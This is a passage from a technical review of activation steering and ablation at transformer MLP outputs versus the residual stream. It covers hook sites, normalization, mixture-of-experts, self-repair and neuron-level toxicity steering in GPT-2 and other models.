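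Grant and colleagues could not hook the layer's output in SmolVLA, a small model whose code calls the parts of each layer directly and bypasses the function that returns that output, so they hooked the MLP instead. Zeroing a layer in SmolVLA therefore removed only the MLP's output and left the rest of the residual stream intact.

| Model and site | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks | Long tasks |
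|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, normal | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| X-VLA, one layer output zeroed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, normal | 74.8% | 87.6% | 65.6% | 41.2% |
| SmolVLA, one MLP output zeroed | 71.0% | 76.5% | 61.8% | 19.2% |

Zeroing the MLP output leaves r, while zeroing a layer's full output leaves nothing. This is a simpler reason to expect the gap than SmolVLA being a far more robust model, though readers would need the note on hooks in the paper's appendix to see it. Grant and colleagues accordingly call the full-layer results upper bounds on how much a layer matters. But the site is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a third model, π0.5, also kept working when they zeroed the full output of some of its later layers.

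A similar doubt applies to another result in the paper. The researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them into the same model during a different task. The robot followed the recorded task in 99.6% of comparisons with π0.5, but in only 52.1% with SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the way SmolVLA interleaves its language and action layers. However, they replaced only MLP outputs in SmolVLA, which would also weaken the effect. GR00T N1.5 reached only 57.0% even though they replaced its full layer outputs, so the evidence does not separate the two explanations.

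Grant and colleagues worked around the restriction in some later experiments. They read r just before the MLP, added m to get the full stream, computed the change they wanted and wrote it back through the MLP output. In general, for any intervention g on the block output, replacing m with g(r + m) − r has the same effect. In the two-dimensional example, removing u from the full stream requires changing the MLP output to (1, −1). An intervention that can also read r can therefore make any change to the stream through the MLP output.

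### Reasons for isolating the MLP

The simplest reason to intervene at the MLP output is to change only what one layer contributes. Scaling, ablation, clamping and replacement have different effects at the two sites, but addition puts the same vector into the stream at either one. Someone who wants to erase a concept will usually want it gone from r as well, but ablating one MLP output leaves it there. Ablating the stream at one point isn't enough either, because later layers can write the concept again. Removing u from the embedding and from every attention and MLP output keeps the stream free of u at every depth. Because projections distribute over sums, this is equivalent to removing u from the stream after every addition.

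Isolating the MLP also helps researchers attribute an effect to a component. If replacing m with its value from another run changes the answer, the difference between the two MLP outputs caused the change. Replacing the block output could not show this, because it also replaces everything carried forward from earlier layers. But adding a vector to m does not show what the MLP does. If adding a vector to the MLP output in layer 10 makes the text cheerful, adding it to the stream after layer 10 has exactly the same effect, so the result is no evidence that this MLP has any role in cheerfulness. Stoehr and colleagues similarly point out that, for any intervention, success at one location does not show that the behaviour resides there, since other locations may work equally well.

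A third argument is that a difference of means at the MLP output should be a cleaner vector, because it leaves out v_r and with it whatever earlier layers had accumulated. Some evidence suggests that the running sum blurs the contributions of individual layers. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) studies models in which each layer learns how much weight to give to earlier vectors. The largest weight in the deep layers of a 28-layer model fell to about 0.2 when those vectors were running sums, because neighbouring sums were so alike, compared with about 0.6 when they were the separate outputs of attention and MLP sublayers. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that neighbouring layers of a pre-normalization model with a billion parameters receive very similar inputs.

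This is weaker support for MLP steering vectors than it might seem. Much of what neighbouring sums share is probably also common to both sets of prompts, so subtracting the averages removes it. v_r keeps the content on which the two sets differ, and some of that may be what one wants to steer. Also, because the MLP computes m from r, differences between the prompts that arise in earlier layers can reappear in m. This is quite likely, given Gerstner and Schütze's finding that many neurons write along a direction they read. The MLP vector therefore excludes r as a term but not necessarily the content from earlier layers, and whether it steers better has to be measured.

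The last reason is convenience, since writing the steering vector into the model's weights avoids extra code at run time. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes steering vectors as "virtual bias terms", a bias being a constant that a layer adds to its output. With a bias b_d, the MLP output is W_d a + b_d, where a is the hidden activation. Adding the scaled steering vector αv to b_d then steers the model permanently. Many current models have no bias at this point, but one can be added.

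In standard models, a fixed steering vector can be stored in a bias at either site, so this is no reason to prefer one over the other. *calibrating activation vectors using norm* puts the vector in the down-projection bias of the layer that writes to the residual stream, and describes this as identical to steering the stream. The equivalence proof shows that this is correct for standard models. *implementing activation steering* states that the bias method generally doesn't work for the stream, but it changes a different bias, that of the layer that reads the activation, using the fact that W(h + v) + b = Wh + (Wv + b). This fails for the stream because many later layers read it, each through its own Norm. The drawback of a stored bias at both sites is that it acts on every token, including the user's prompt, at one fixed strength.

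The MLP output does have an advantage for other interventions. For a direction u of length 1, replacing W_d with

W_d − u(uᵀW_d)

removes u from the MLP output on every input (any bias needs the same treatment). The change is a rank-one edit. Multiplying W_d and the bias by c scales the output, and a clamp needs the rank-one edit plus a bias. None of these has a counterpart for the block output within a single layer's weights, because r bypasses the MLP entirely.

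### A Norm after the MLP

Gemma 2, like Gemma 3, has a Norm between the MLP and the stream:

x_next = r + Norm(m)

This Norm divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. With these numbers set to one, m = (1, 2) becomes about (0.63, 1.26), and the block output is (4.63, 2.26). Adding 2u to the block output gives (4.63, 4.26). Adding 2u to m instead gives (1, 4), which the Norm turns into (0.34, 1.37), making the block output (4.34, 2.37). Adding 2u before the Norm therefore raises the block output along u by only 0.11 instead of 2, and lowers the other coordinate by 0.29.

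A larger α does not solve the problem. As α grows, the output of the Norm approaches (0, 1.41), so the component along u in the block output can never exceed 2.41. Doubling m has no effect. In such models, a hook on the MLP module adds the vector before the Norm, so the effect of the rescaling can be mistaken for evidence that the MLP output is a poor site for steering. Adding the vector after the Norm restores the equivalence. Writing the vector into the down-projection bias fails because the bias is also added before the Norm, an exception that *calibrating activation vectors using norm* does not mention.

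The original 2017 transformer used another arrangement, x_next = Norm(r + m). Adding a vector to m is then the same as adding it to the sum before the Norm, but not to the block output. Zhu and colleagues show that this Norm in effect multiplies both r and m by a number that depends on their variances and their correlation. Adding a steering vector to m changes that number, so it also changes how much r contributes to the block output.

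### Parallel sublayers and mixtures of experts

Some models, including GPT-J, run attention and the MLP side by side, so that both read the same input:

x_next = x + Attn(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x))

This is still a plain sum, so adding a vector to the MLP output still equals adding it to the block output. Adding the vector to the attention output now gives the same block output too, because the MLP no longer takes the attention output of its own layer as input. In the standard block it does, so the added vector also changes what the MLP computes, which is the case *pre MLP steering* covers. Results that compare steering after attention with steering after the MLP may therefore not carry over between the two layouts.

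A mixture-of-experts layer also preserves the equivalence, provided that one adds the vector to the combined output. Inside the layer, the output is a weighted sum over the few experts that the router has chosen:

m = p_1 E_1(h) + p_2 E_2(h) + …

A vector added to the output of expert 1 reaches the residual stream multiplied by p_1, and only for tokens that the router sends to that expert, so its presence and strength in the stream depend on the input. This could be useful if an expert happens to handle the kind of text one wants to steer. In the first several layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, however, a fixed function of the token's identity chooses the experts, so a vector added to the output of one of those experts would act on the same set of tokens in every context.

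Writing a vector into a bias also takes more care in a mixture-of-experts layer. If the routing weights p sum to one, adding αv to every expert's output bias adds exactly αv to the layer's output. In models such as DeepSeek-V4, it is simpler to add the bias to a shared expert, which processes every token and whose output is added with a weight of one.

### Models with several residual streams

The hyper-connections in *DeepSeek-V4* build on a design by Zhu and colleagues, typically with n = 4 parallel streams. The update for one sublayer is

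X_next = BX + C F(AX)

Here X holds the n streams and F is an attention or MLP sublayer. A combines the streams into one input, B mixes the streams with each other, and C distributes the sublayer's output across the streams, with one weight per stream. The MLP output is still one vector of d numbers, but the block output is now n such vectors, so the two sites no longer have the same size.

Adding v to the MLP output adds c_i v to stream i, where c_i is the stream's weight in C. DeepSeek-V4 computes these weights for each token, and each lies between 0 and 2. If two streams have weights 0.5 and 1.5, adding (0, 2) to the MLP output adds (0, 1) to the first stream and (0, 3) to the second. Getting the same effect by changing the streams directly would require reading the weights for that token and adding c_i v to each stream i.

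B then mixes the vector across the streams in every later layer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that in a 27-billion-parameter model with the original design, the combined mixing of many layers could in the worst case amplify a signal about 3,000 times. The paper's fix, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, is to make the entries of B non-negative and force each row and each column to sum to one. Mixing then spreads a steering vector from one stream to the others without changing the sum of its parts.

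Ablation has a different problem in these models because the streams partly duplicate each other. *Ablate and Rescue* set two streams to zero in a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, measured how far the model's predictions moved, then restored one of the two. The restored stream undid 58 to 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair. Removing a concept from a single stream would therefore probably leave much of it available in the others. The researchers also had to hold the mixing weights at their normal values, since zeroing a stream would otherwise have changed them.

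### Models that choose among earlier outputs

*Attention Residuals* departs furthest from the standard design, because in its full version no running sum exists. Each sublayer builds its own input from the outputs of all earlier sublayers:

h_l = α_0 y_0 + α_1 y_1 + … + α_(l−1) y_(l−1)

Here y_0 is the embedding, y_i is the output of sublayer i, and the weights α sum to one (they are unrelated to the steering strength). Sublayer l has its own learned query vector and gives more weight to the outputs that match it. A vector added to an MLP output therefore reaches each later sublayer with a different weight. It also changes how well that output matches the queries, which changes the weight given to the rest of that MLP's output.

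In a standard model, a vector added to the residual stream stays there for all later layers. In this design, only sublayer l reads a vector added to its input h_l, because the next sublayer builds a new input from the stored outputs. The vector affects later sublayers only by changing what sublayer l writes. A vector added to the MLP output can reach all later layers directly, so code that steers a layer's input instead will have a more limited effect than its author probably expects.

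The more practical version, Block Attention Residuals, partly restores the old equivalence. It divides the network into about eight groups, keeps an ordinary running sum within each group and applies the learned weights only between groups. Adding a vector to an MLP output is then equivalent to adding it to the group's running sum just after that MLP, but still not to adding it to the next sublayer's input. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a recent model of this kind with groups of four transformer blocks.

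There is little evidence so far on steering models that learn to weight the outputs of their earlier layers. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (Zhao, 2026) borrows the weighting scheme to spread one steering vector over several layers. With a vector for a concise persona, this shortened replies by about 19 characters more than adding the vector at one layer. But Zhao tested two small Qwen models with ordinary residual sums, so the result does not show how steering works in models that learn the weighting.

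## What later layers do with a changed MLP output

A steering vector added to an MLP output becomes part of the residual stream, and every later sublayer at that position reads the changed sum. The vector can affect the next word in three ways. It stays in the stream up to the output matrix, where it directly raises some word scores and lowers others. It also changes what later attention heads copy and what later MLPs compute. Adding a fixed vector to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the block output, so research on steering the residual stream applies here too.

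### Direct and indirect effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these routes using terms from the study of causation. The direct effect of a change is how it would alter the logits if every later sublayer still wrote what it wrote in the unchanged run. The total effect is how it alters the logits when later sublayers respond as usual. The indirect effect is the effect on the logits that comes through those responses.

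If we ignore the learned multipliers in the final Norm, the direct effect of adding αv is to change the logit of token w by α(e_w · v)/s, where e_w is the token's row in the output matrix and s is the number by which the final Norm divides. This is vocabulary projection applied to the steering vector. It gives the whole effect only if the outputs of later layers don't change.

A changed MLP output can affect a later attention head through both its attention weights and its values. The head computes queries and keys from its input and uses them to set how much weight each position gets. It also computes a value vector for each position, averages these vectors with those weights, and writes the result to the stream. Suppose we add the same v at every position and ignore Norm. All the values then shift by the same amount, and because the weights sum to one, the head's output shifts by a fixed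 vector whatever the weights are. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied three models and found that steering acted mostly through the values and little through the attention weights, since freezing all attention scores at their unsteered levels reduced performance by only 8.83%.

### Strength relative to the stream

Both routes pass through Norm, so the effect of a vector depends on its length relative to the stream's. Suppose the stream has length 10 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 5. The sum has length 11.2. After rescaling the sum to length 1, the added vector has length 0.45 and the original content has length 0.89, down from the 1 it would have had without the addition. If the stream has length 100, the same vector has length 0.05 after rescaling and the original content barely changes.

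The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector added early may be a large part of the input to the next few layers but a small part of what reaches the output matrix. Early steering therefore has to work mainly by changing what later layers compute, while late steering can affect the output words directly. A fair comparison between vectors measured at the MLP output and in the stream should match their lengths relative to the stream.

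Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

W Norm(h + αv + R(α))

where W is the output matrix, h is the stream at the steered layer and R(α) is the sum of everything that later sublayers write. Each of those sublayers reads a rescaled input, so R(α) cannot grow beyond a fixed limit. At moderate strengths, the later layers' responses can matter as much as the vector itself or more, but at very high strengths only the direct path counts. At α = 200, for example, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter" with a vector for joy, and "algebra" and "geometric" with one for maths.

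Between these extremes, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, while the probability of a few words keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which every word belongs to one concept. In that model, words outside the target concept peak at a lower α than words inside it, so over some range of α the target words are still becoming more likely while the others are becoming less likely. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

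The simplified model has no Norm and no R(α), so the proof covers only the direct path. Experiments on eleven real language models showed the same peaks and mostly the same S-shaped curves. The exceptions came at strengths where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down. The peak's location also depends on the prompt, so no single α is best for every input. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest strength at which the text is still coherent, then choosing the value below it that most strongly expresses the concept within a set limit on prediction error.

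### Trained vectors in the last two layers

The routes are easiest to separate near the end of the network, where few sublayers remain. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers). In each run, they froze the model's weights, added one vector to the residual stream after one layer, and trained that vector by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. They then measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The third-to-last site in the table is a control, for which they trained a vector inside the last layer, between attention and the MLP.

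| Where the trained vector enters | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| After the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| After the next-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| In the last layer, just after attention | 38.8% | 19.9% |
| After every layer (one vector each) | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| No vector, all weights trained | 43.8% | 26.4% |

A vector added after the last layer acts only through the direct path. In Qwen it pointed towards the token "To" and mainly made the answer start with that word. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt without any steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the vector favoured "Step" as the first word, and the effect was weaker. A large gain on a benchmark can therefore come from a simple change to the output.

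The vector for the next-to-last layer passes through one more block, and Sinii and colleagues tested which parts of that block its effect depends on. When they added the already trained vector after the block, so that it could act only through the output matrix, it did about as well as the vector trained for the last layer. When they added it between attention and the MLP, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. In Qwen, feeding it to the values of one attention head recovered the rest of the gain, while changing the queries or keys of any single head did little.

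That head adds a fixed vector wherever it attends, so adding a different vector just after attention should be able to produce the full effect. The control confirmed this, scoring close to the next-to-last layer in both models. Steering here therefore does not need attention, although the original vector may still have acted through it. In Llama, no single head explained the gap, and several may contribute together.

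The control also isolates the effect of the last MLP. A vector added just after attention and one added after the last layer differ only in whether that MLP receives them as input, and the vector it received scored about 9 points higher in Qwen and 5 in Llama. In Qwen, that vector also changed which continuations were likely. For example, it made the model more likely to continue with "calculations" instead of "solution", or to start a comment in Python code. Subramani and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they moved a trained vector past the last MLP of GPT-2. The output of the last MLP is therefore a poor place to steer anything more complex than a preference for certain words.

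Sinii and colleagues also found that a Norm can block most of a vector's effect. In Qwen, vectors added after layers 23 and 24 (counting from 0) reached about 21%, compared with 35.5% for layer 22 and 38.2% for layer 25. When they trained vectors at each step between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25, performance recovered once the vector was added after layer 25's input Norm. A bad result for one layer's MLP output may therefore be due to the next layer's Norm.

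### How the change drifts over many layers

Most steering happens in the middle of the network, so many layers follow it. The term αv stays in the sum through the last layer, but the later layers' responses can become larger than αv. For vectors trained at each layer of the two models, Sinii and colleagues measured the change in the stream at every later layer and compared the direction of that change on individual tokens with the average direction.

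In the layer after the vector was added, the change was still similar across tokens. Its typical cosine similarity to the average change (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) was at least 0.8 in Qwen and sometimes nearer 0.75 in Llama. The similarity fell with depth, reaching 0.31 by layer 25 for a vector added after the first layer of Qwen. By then the part of the change specific to each token was about three times as long as the part common to all tokens, so the change depended mostly on the context.

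In Qwen, the similarity rose again near the output. After the last layer, the average changes caused by steering at different earlier layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the vector trained for the last layer. Steering at most layers therefore pushed the final residual stream in much the same direction. At intermediate layers, however, the change arriving from earlier steering was often almost perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. All these vectors were trained for maths, and it is unclear how far the pattern holds for other purposes.

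### Later MLPs cancel part of what earlier layers write

Some of these responses work against the change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The opposition between neighbours was strongest in the first two thirds of the network, and GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show it.

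The MLPs did most of the cancelling. Their outputs opposed both the previous MLP output and the attention output just before them, while attention outputs tended to reinforce one another. To test for cause and effect, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by values between 0 and 2. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the multiplier, but beyond a doubling, its ability to respond began to decline.

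The next layer cancels some additions and amplifies others. Suppose we add one unit of some direction to the stream and the next layer then writes λ units of it, so that the stream carries 1 + λ units. Patrawala and colleagues estimated λ for the main directions in the previous layer's output, in cases where the two layers opposed each other. The values clustered around −1, where the next layer removes the whole addition, and around 0.5, where it increases the addition by half. One interpretation is that a layer writes several possible meanings of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but Patrawala and colleagues did not test this.

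The finding is a possible problem for steering vectors measured at the MLP output. Such a vector contains only what one layer has just written, and the next layer may remove much of it. A difference of means measured in the stream also contains material from earlier layers that the layers in between have not removed. The MLP vector may therefore lose more of its strength in the next layer than the stream vector does. No steering experiment has tested this directly, but Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancelling may be one reason steering often needs very high strengths, and that steering might work better in directions that the next layer doesn't cancel.

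The evidence on where cancelling occurs is also somewhat inconsistent. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of gated models and found that neurons that reduce what they detect are most common in the last layers. Patrawala and colleagues measured whole outputs on real text, which depend on how strongly each neuron fires and with which sign.

### Self-repair after an ablation

If later layers respond to an added vector, they should also respond when part of their input is missing. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared that layer's direct effect on the top word with the total effect of replacing it. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the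 direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers lose an input they rely on.

Two responses explained the difference. In some cases, a later attention layer raised the same word's score more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top word, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the word was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. After an ablation at layer 23, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' direct effects, and nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

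Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that the compensation also occurs on ordinary text, not just factual prompts, and when single attention heads are ablated rather than whole layers. In several models, ablating many of the later-layer heads had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it outweighed the direct harm, so that the ablation improved the prediction.

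Part of this repair comes from the final Norm and involves no response from any attention head or MLP. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so Norm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution counts for more. If s is the divisor before the ablation and s′ the divisor after it, and later sublayers do not respond, the change in a word's logit is

(s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × (change in direct effect)

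Suppose a word has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and s/s′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the length of the stream therefore offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that this is only a rough guide. Steering has the opposite side effect, because adding a vector usually lengthens the stream and so reduces all existing contributions.

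The rest of the repair comes from later sublayers, and a few MLP neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. These neurons had often been cancelling part of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1.0 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt.

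This example needs no special mechanism for repairing damage, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the same is true of self-repair in general. The researchers asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation for the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of later units changed. Of 81 later units, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those already worked against the main neurons in the unmodified model. A backup that switches on only after damage would have responded only once the change passed a threshold.

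Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to Norm, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two studies ablated different components and measured different outputs, so the share probably varies by task. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, and their 52 units are not a representative sample because they selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. But a proportional response fits Patrawala and colleagues' scaling experiment and would explain why later layers both compensate for ablations and weaken added vectors.

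### Ablating an MLP as a test and as a way of steering

Because of self-repair, a small effect from ablating an MLP is only weak evidence that the MLP does little. When Grant and colleagues zeroed single MLP outputs in SmolVLA, the robot kept most of its performance on three of four groups of tasks, but later layers may have partly compensated for the missing output. Researchers can check for this by also measuring the direct effect, with all later sublayers held at their normal outputs. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. Compensation has limits, since Merullo and colleagues nearly eliminated recall in BLOOM by removing 24 MLPs.

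The choice of replacement matters too. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting outputs to zero, because this changes the length of the residual stream the most. In a small model, zeroing one head's output could even raise the score of the word that the head had been promoting. Ahmad and colleagues add that zeroing removes a different amount of the relevant signal on every prompt, and can overshoot into the opposite signal. A useful control is a change of the same length that is unrelated to what the component computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used this control in a vision model and found that compensation depended on the content of the removed block, not the size of the change.

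Most of these measurements come from ablating attention layers or heads. The closest evidence for MLPs comes from the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues manipulated, but nobody has established how much of a typical MLP's contribution later layers restore.

Self-repair makes ablation less reliable as a way to suppress a behaviour. Later layers may restore part of what ablation removed, and ablating a late MLP that lowers the probability of the model's top word will make that word more likely. When later layers cancel half of an added vector, one can double α to compensate, though this makes the text somewhat worse. Ablation can't be strengthened this way, because the output is already zero. Going further requires subtracting a vector or multiplying the output by a negative number.

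## Steering individual neurons and features inside an MLP layer

Most of the interventions above treat the MLP output as one vector. That vector is a sum of value vectors, one per neuron, so one can also steer by rescaling a few of them.

### Changing the weights in the sum

To steer through neurons, one chooses a few terms of the sum m = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + …, replaces each activation a_i with a new value a_i′, and lets the down-projection add everything up as usual. The MLP output then changes by

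Δm = Σ (a_i′ − a_i) v_i

where the sum runs over the chosen neurons. The change is a weighted sum of their value vectors, so it stays within the span of those vectors whatever activations one sets.

Suppose two neurons have the value vectors v_1 = (1, 0, 2) and v_2 = (0, 1, 1), and the current text gives them activations of 2 and 0. Tripling both activations changes the output by 4v_1 = (4, 0, 8). Fixing both at 3 changes it by v_1 + 3v_2 = (1, 3, 5). Every possible change has the form (s, t, 2s + t), so steering these two neurons cannot add (0, 0, 1) to the output, though a steering vector could add it directly. This limit matters only for small sets of neurons, since combinations of all the value vectors in an MLP can usually produce any vector.

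Fixing a normally silent neuron at a value c is almost the same as adding the fixed vector c v_i. Multiplying a neuron's activation, by contrast, changes the output only on inputs that activate the neuron. One generally can't reproduce this from the MLP output m alone, because m has fewer entries than the hidden activation and does not determine how active each neuron was. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant is equivalent to multiplying its column of W_d by that constant, so one can store the change in the model's weights. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes this kind of scaling as the simplest intervention on neurons, and also steers groups of neurons along the main directions in which their activations vary together.

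### Choosing the neurons

The quickest way to choose neurons is to look for value vectors whose top tokens, when projected onto the vocabulary, express the concept. A probe trained on the residual stream makes the search more automatic, because one can take the value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's weights. Both methods use only what a neuron writes. One can instead run the model on labelled texts and choose the neurons whose activations best detect the concept, but a neuron that detects toxic text, for example, does not necessarily help the model generate it.

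Gradients are a more direct test because they estimate how much the model's output would change if a neuron became slightly more active. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used a gradient-based method to find the neurons Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form when the other neurons were held at their average activations. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, steering small sets of neurons that link the city to its state changed the answer.

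In the same paper, steering with individual entries of the MLP output m took about 100 times as many units as steering with neurons. The likely reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives each neuron its own role, while nothing ties a concept to a single entry of m. Fine-grained steering therefore has to happen before the down-projection.

### Raising harmless value vectors in GPT-2

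In their 2022 study, Geva and colleagues found that MLPs work mainly by promoting words. They reasoned that they could make GPT-2 less toxic by strengthening neurons that promote harmless words, without having to find the toxic ones. They read the top tokens of the value vectors and picked ten that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes. They then fixed the activations of the corresponding neurons at 3, a relatively high value. For comparison, they let an automatic toxicity classifier choose ten value vectors.

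The test used 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. GPT-2 continued each one by 20 tokens, and the classifier rated the toxicity of the continuation. Perplexity measured how much steering worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten value vectors chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
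| Ten value vectors chosen by the classifier | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banning a list of words | 46.9% | – |

Self-debiasing finds the words that become more likely when the model is encouraged to be toxic, and lowers their probability. Fixing the activations of ten hand-picked neurons, about 0.01% of the total, reduced toxicity more but also raised perplexity more. The choice of neurons clearly mattered, since ten chosen with a classifier had little effect. Geva and colleagues found that concepts related to safety worked better than generally harmless ones. Because the activations were fixed, the neurons promoted words related to their concepts about equally in every context. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change of subject rather than more civil language, and a toxicity score does not separate the two.

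### Preference training leaves toxic value vectors in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that promote toxic text in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments, reaching 94% accuracy, and took the 128 value vectors closest to the probe. The top tokens for many of these vectors included swear words or insults such as "idiots" and "stupid".

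To test the vectors, Lee and colleagues subtracted one at a time from the residual stream at the last layer, at a strength that raised perplexity from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. Subtracting one of the most toxic value vectors lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's weight vector instead lowered it to 0.245. The value vector result shows that the vector's direction promotes toxic text, but the experiment does not test the neuron itself, whose activation stayed the same. The probe may have worked better because it is not limited to a single neuron's direction.

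Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred continuations more likely relative to rejected ones. After training on up to 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, the toxicity score was 0.208. The weights, including the toxic value vectors, had hardly changed, but the neurons for those vectors fired less on prompts that had previously led to toxic text. Small changes spread over earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate these neurons. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic value vectors without removing them. To support this, they showed that a small further change to the model could restore its original toxicity.

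### A few neurons explain little of the change

DPO probably doesn't work mainly by quieting toxic neurons, because quieting them directly reproduces less than a quarter of its effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the 256 neurons in each of four models whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe, and set their activations in the original model to their averages after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The toxic-neuron explanation came from GPT-2 Medium, where it fits best.

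DPO slightly changed the activations of all neurons. Just over half contributed less to the toxic direction afterwards, and the rest contributed more. The first group included neurons with value vectors pointing towards toxicity, which became less active, and neurons with value vectors pointing the opposite way, which became more active. When Yang and colleagues set every neuron in this group to its average post-DPO activation, toxicity fell about as much as with DPO itself, or more. The table gives average toxicity scores.

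| Model | Unmodified | DPO | 256 toxic neurons set | Half of all neurons set | 1% rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

Fixing half of all neurons at an average value stops them from responding to the text, which could make the output blander. But toxicity rose when the other half were set to their post-DPO values, so the direction of the changes matters. The intervention that reduced toxicity more than DPO left out the neurons whose changes under DPO increased toxicity, which makes its result less surprising.

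The last column shows a steering method that needs no DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons whose value vectors were most aligned with or against the probe and changed each activation by 1%, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. If s_i is +1 when v_i points towards the toxic direction and −1 when it points away, the MLP output changes by

Δm = −0.01 Σ |a_i| s_i v_i

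Every term in this sum moves the output away from toxicity, so the small changes add up. The terms' other components point in many different directions and should partly cancel. The method only rescales existing neurons, but it rescales so many that the result is probably close to adding a steering vector at every MLP output.

Rescaling also worked better than subtracting the probe at the last layer, which left Llama's toxicity score at 0.335 and raised its log-perplexity from 1.94 to 2.72. Rescaling raised log-perplexity only to 1.96. However, it made Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the originals less closely, lowering the similarity score from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO barely changed that score. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) likewise treats toxicity as a subspace shared across the whole model.

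### Scaling every neuron while limiting side effects

A neuron that promotes unwanted text may also do useful work, and a method that considers only the target behaviour will disturb both. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, give every MLP neuron in the model its own multiplier:

c_i = 1 + k g_i / (F_i + λ)

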